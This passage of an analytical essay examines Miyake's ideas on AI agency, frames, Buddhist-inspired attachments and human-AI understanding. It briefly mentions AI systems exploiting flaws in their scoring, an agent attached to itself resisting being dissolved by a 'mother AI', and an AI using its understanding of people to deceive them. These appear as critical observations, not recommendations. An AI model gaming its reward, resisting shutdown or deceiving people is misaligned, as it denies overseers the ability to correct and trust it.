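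The claim about frames is harder to test. A request for a computer program is a frame, and an agent that writes the program has stayed inside it. But to write the program, the agent must divide the work into smaller problems that the user never mentioned, as a human programmer does. If only the outermost frame counts, Miyake's claim is easier to defend but less informative about what AI can do.

Miyake lists driving among the open problems, so it is a direct test. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, and according to its published analyses, they are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. City traffic is full of chance events, so AI can handle at least one open problem at scale.

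Miyake's grid still suggests where such a car might fail. Suppose police cars are holding back traffic on a motorway in an arrangement the car has never encountered. A human driver would probably understand this as an order to stop, but a car that treated the police cars as ordinary obstacles might try to get around them.

AI systems that learn from a score sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring in ways their designers never intended. Such a system leaves the frame its designers intended but stays inside the one they built. That alone does not make it a subject in Miyake's sense, because its aim still comes from training, much as the tick's aim comes from inheritance.

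Translation, programming and driving do not settle that question either. They show intellectual ability, but the quality of a taxi ride does not depend on whether the agent is the starting point of its own action. Miyake could be wrong about what AI can do and still right that it lacks subjecthood. But he offers no test for subjecthood, and without one his forecast for the 2030s would be hard to check.

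### Attachments and mutual understanding

An agent that starts its own actions needs some reason to act. Miyake had proposed one seven years earlier in *Mindfulness and AI* (miyayou, 2019), a set of slides for a book launch. There he contrasts AI with Buddhism, which tries to free people from *bonnō*, the desires and attachments that trouble the mind. An AI has no *bonnō*, so Miyake wants to find a way to give it some.

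He bases this on the Yogācāra school, which holds that the world consists of consciousness. In the version he quotes, a storehouse consciousness contains the seeds of all experience, and another layer of the mind clings to it as "I". What arises from the storehouse makes things appear to people in various ways, which Miyake equates with attachment. He asks whether a program could reproduce the process by which recognition arises from the storehouse, which he says leads to the phenomenologists' intentionality.

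The idea addresses a gap in his game characters, which have worlds specific to them but no stake in those worlds. Food stands out to a hungry animal because the animal needs it. But Miyake does not explain how a programmer would produce such a need, or how it would differ from the reward a fighting-game character receives for doing damage. He comes closest to a mechanism in the January 2019 lecture, where he gives the self an impulse to preserve itself and an opposite impulse to break its own constancy by acting. In the same lecture, he asks how one might remove attachments from an AI again, and assigns that task to Zen.

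In the 2026 slides, Miyake's plan for society includes a "mother AI" that creates agents, gives them knowledge, then dissolves them and absorbs what they have learned. An agent with a strong attachment to itself would have a reason to resist being dissolved, though Miyake does not connect attachment with this plan.

In his 2022 talk, Miyake considers how people and AI could understand each other. He links them through information, the unconscious, the body and the environment at once. He calls these links loops of synchrony, and describes one as slow and strong. He writes that beings that share the same roots can understand each other. Two people carrying a table downstairs (again, not his example) adjust to each other through its weight and the width of the stairs, mostly without speaking. An AI that only exchanges text with a person is not part of that kind of loop.

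By July 2026 he sounded less hopeful. In the sample course, miyayou writes that people and AI generally cannot understand each other, and that people cannot understand one another either. He attributes this to the complexity of the environment and to each of them having a different world, which is close to Uexküll's view. A game can still bring them together because it gives them a simpler environment to share.

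When a member of the study group asked Miyake how games differ from the digital side of real society, he replied that a game stands apart from reality and concentrates its problems around a story, roles and a setting. The real world and its digital counterpart, however, keep extending each other. A city therefore lacks the simplicity that makes understanding possible in a game.

### Whose aims?

Miyake expects people to stop using many separate applications and rely on a single agent that serves them. The study group's secretariat summarized his future society as one where people and the city's AI cooperate through agents. The agent would then have to serve its user and cooperate with the city, and it might have attachments of its own. During a flood, a resident might ask it for a route home to fetch a pet while the city orders everyone out of the district. Miyake gives no rule for whether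 the agent should obey the resident or the city.

His remark about cooperation makes this harder. A true partner has to remain a separate individual who can refuse, so an agent can't be both a partner in this sense and a servant that always complies.

Miyake does not discuss AI safety or alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) in the 2026 slides or in the ministry's summary of his talk. A brief search of Japanese sources found no direct statement elsewhere. The closest he comes is a slide from the 2022 talk that outlines a story, recognisably James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. In the story, after an AI on the Moon nearly kills some people, the scientist Dr Dyer argues that it is more important to make an AI understand people than to give it rules. This is a character's opinion, which Miyake does not adopt on the slide, and understanding people would not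 be enough anyway, since an AI could use that understanding to deceive them.

A member at the May meeting also asked what work would remain for people whose boss and colleagues were AIs. Miyake answered that AI will find it very hard to understand human society, so people will use skills such as planning and negotiation to close frames, for instance by defining what a system must do. People would therefore still choose the aims for as long as AI cannot set frames. But Miyake also expects autonomous AI to set its own frames, and he does not say who would then decide which ones it may choose.
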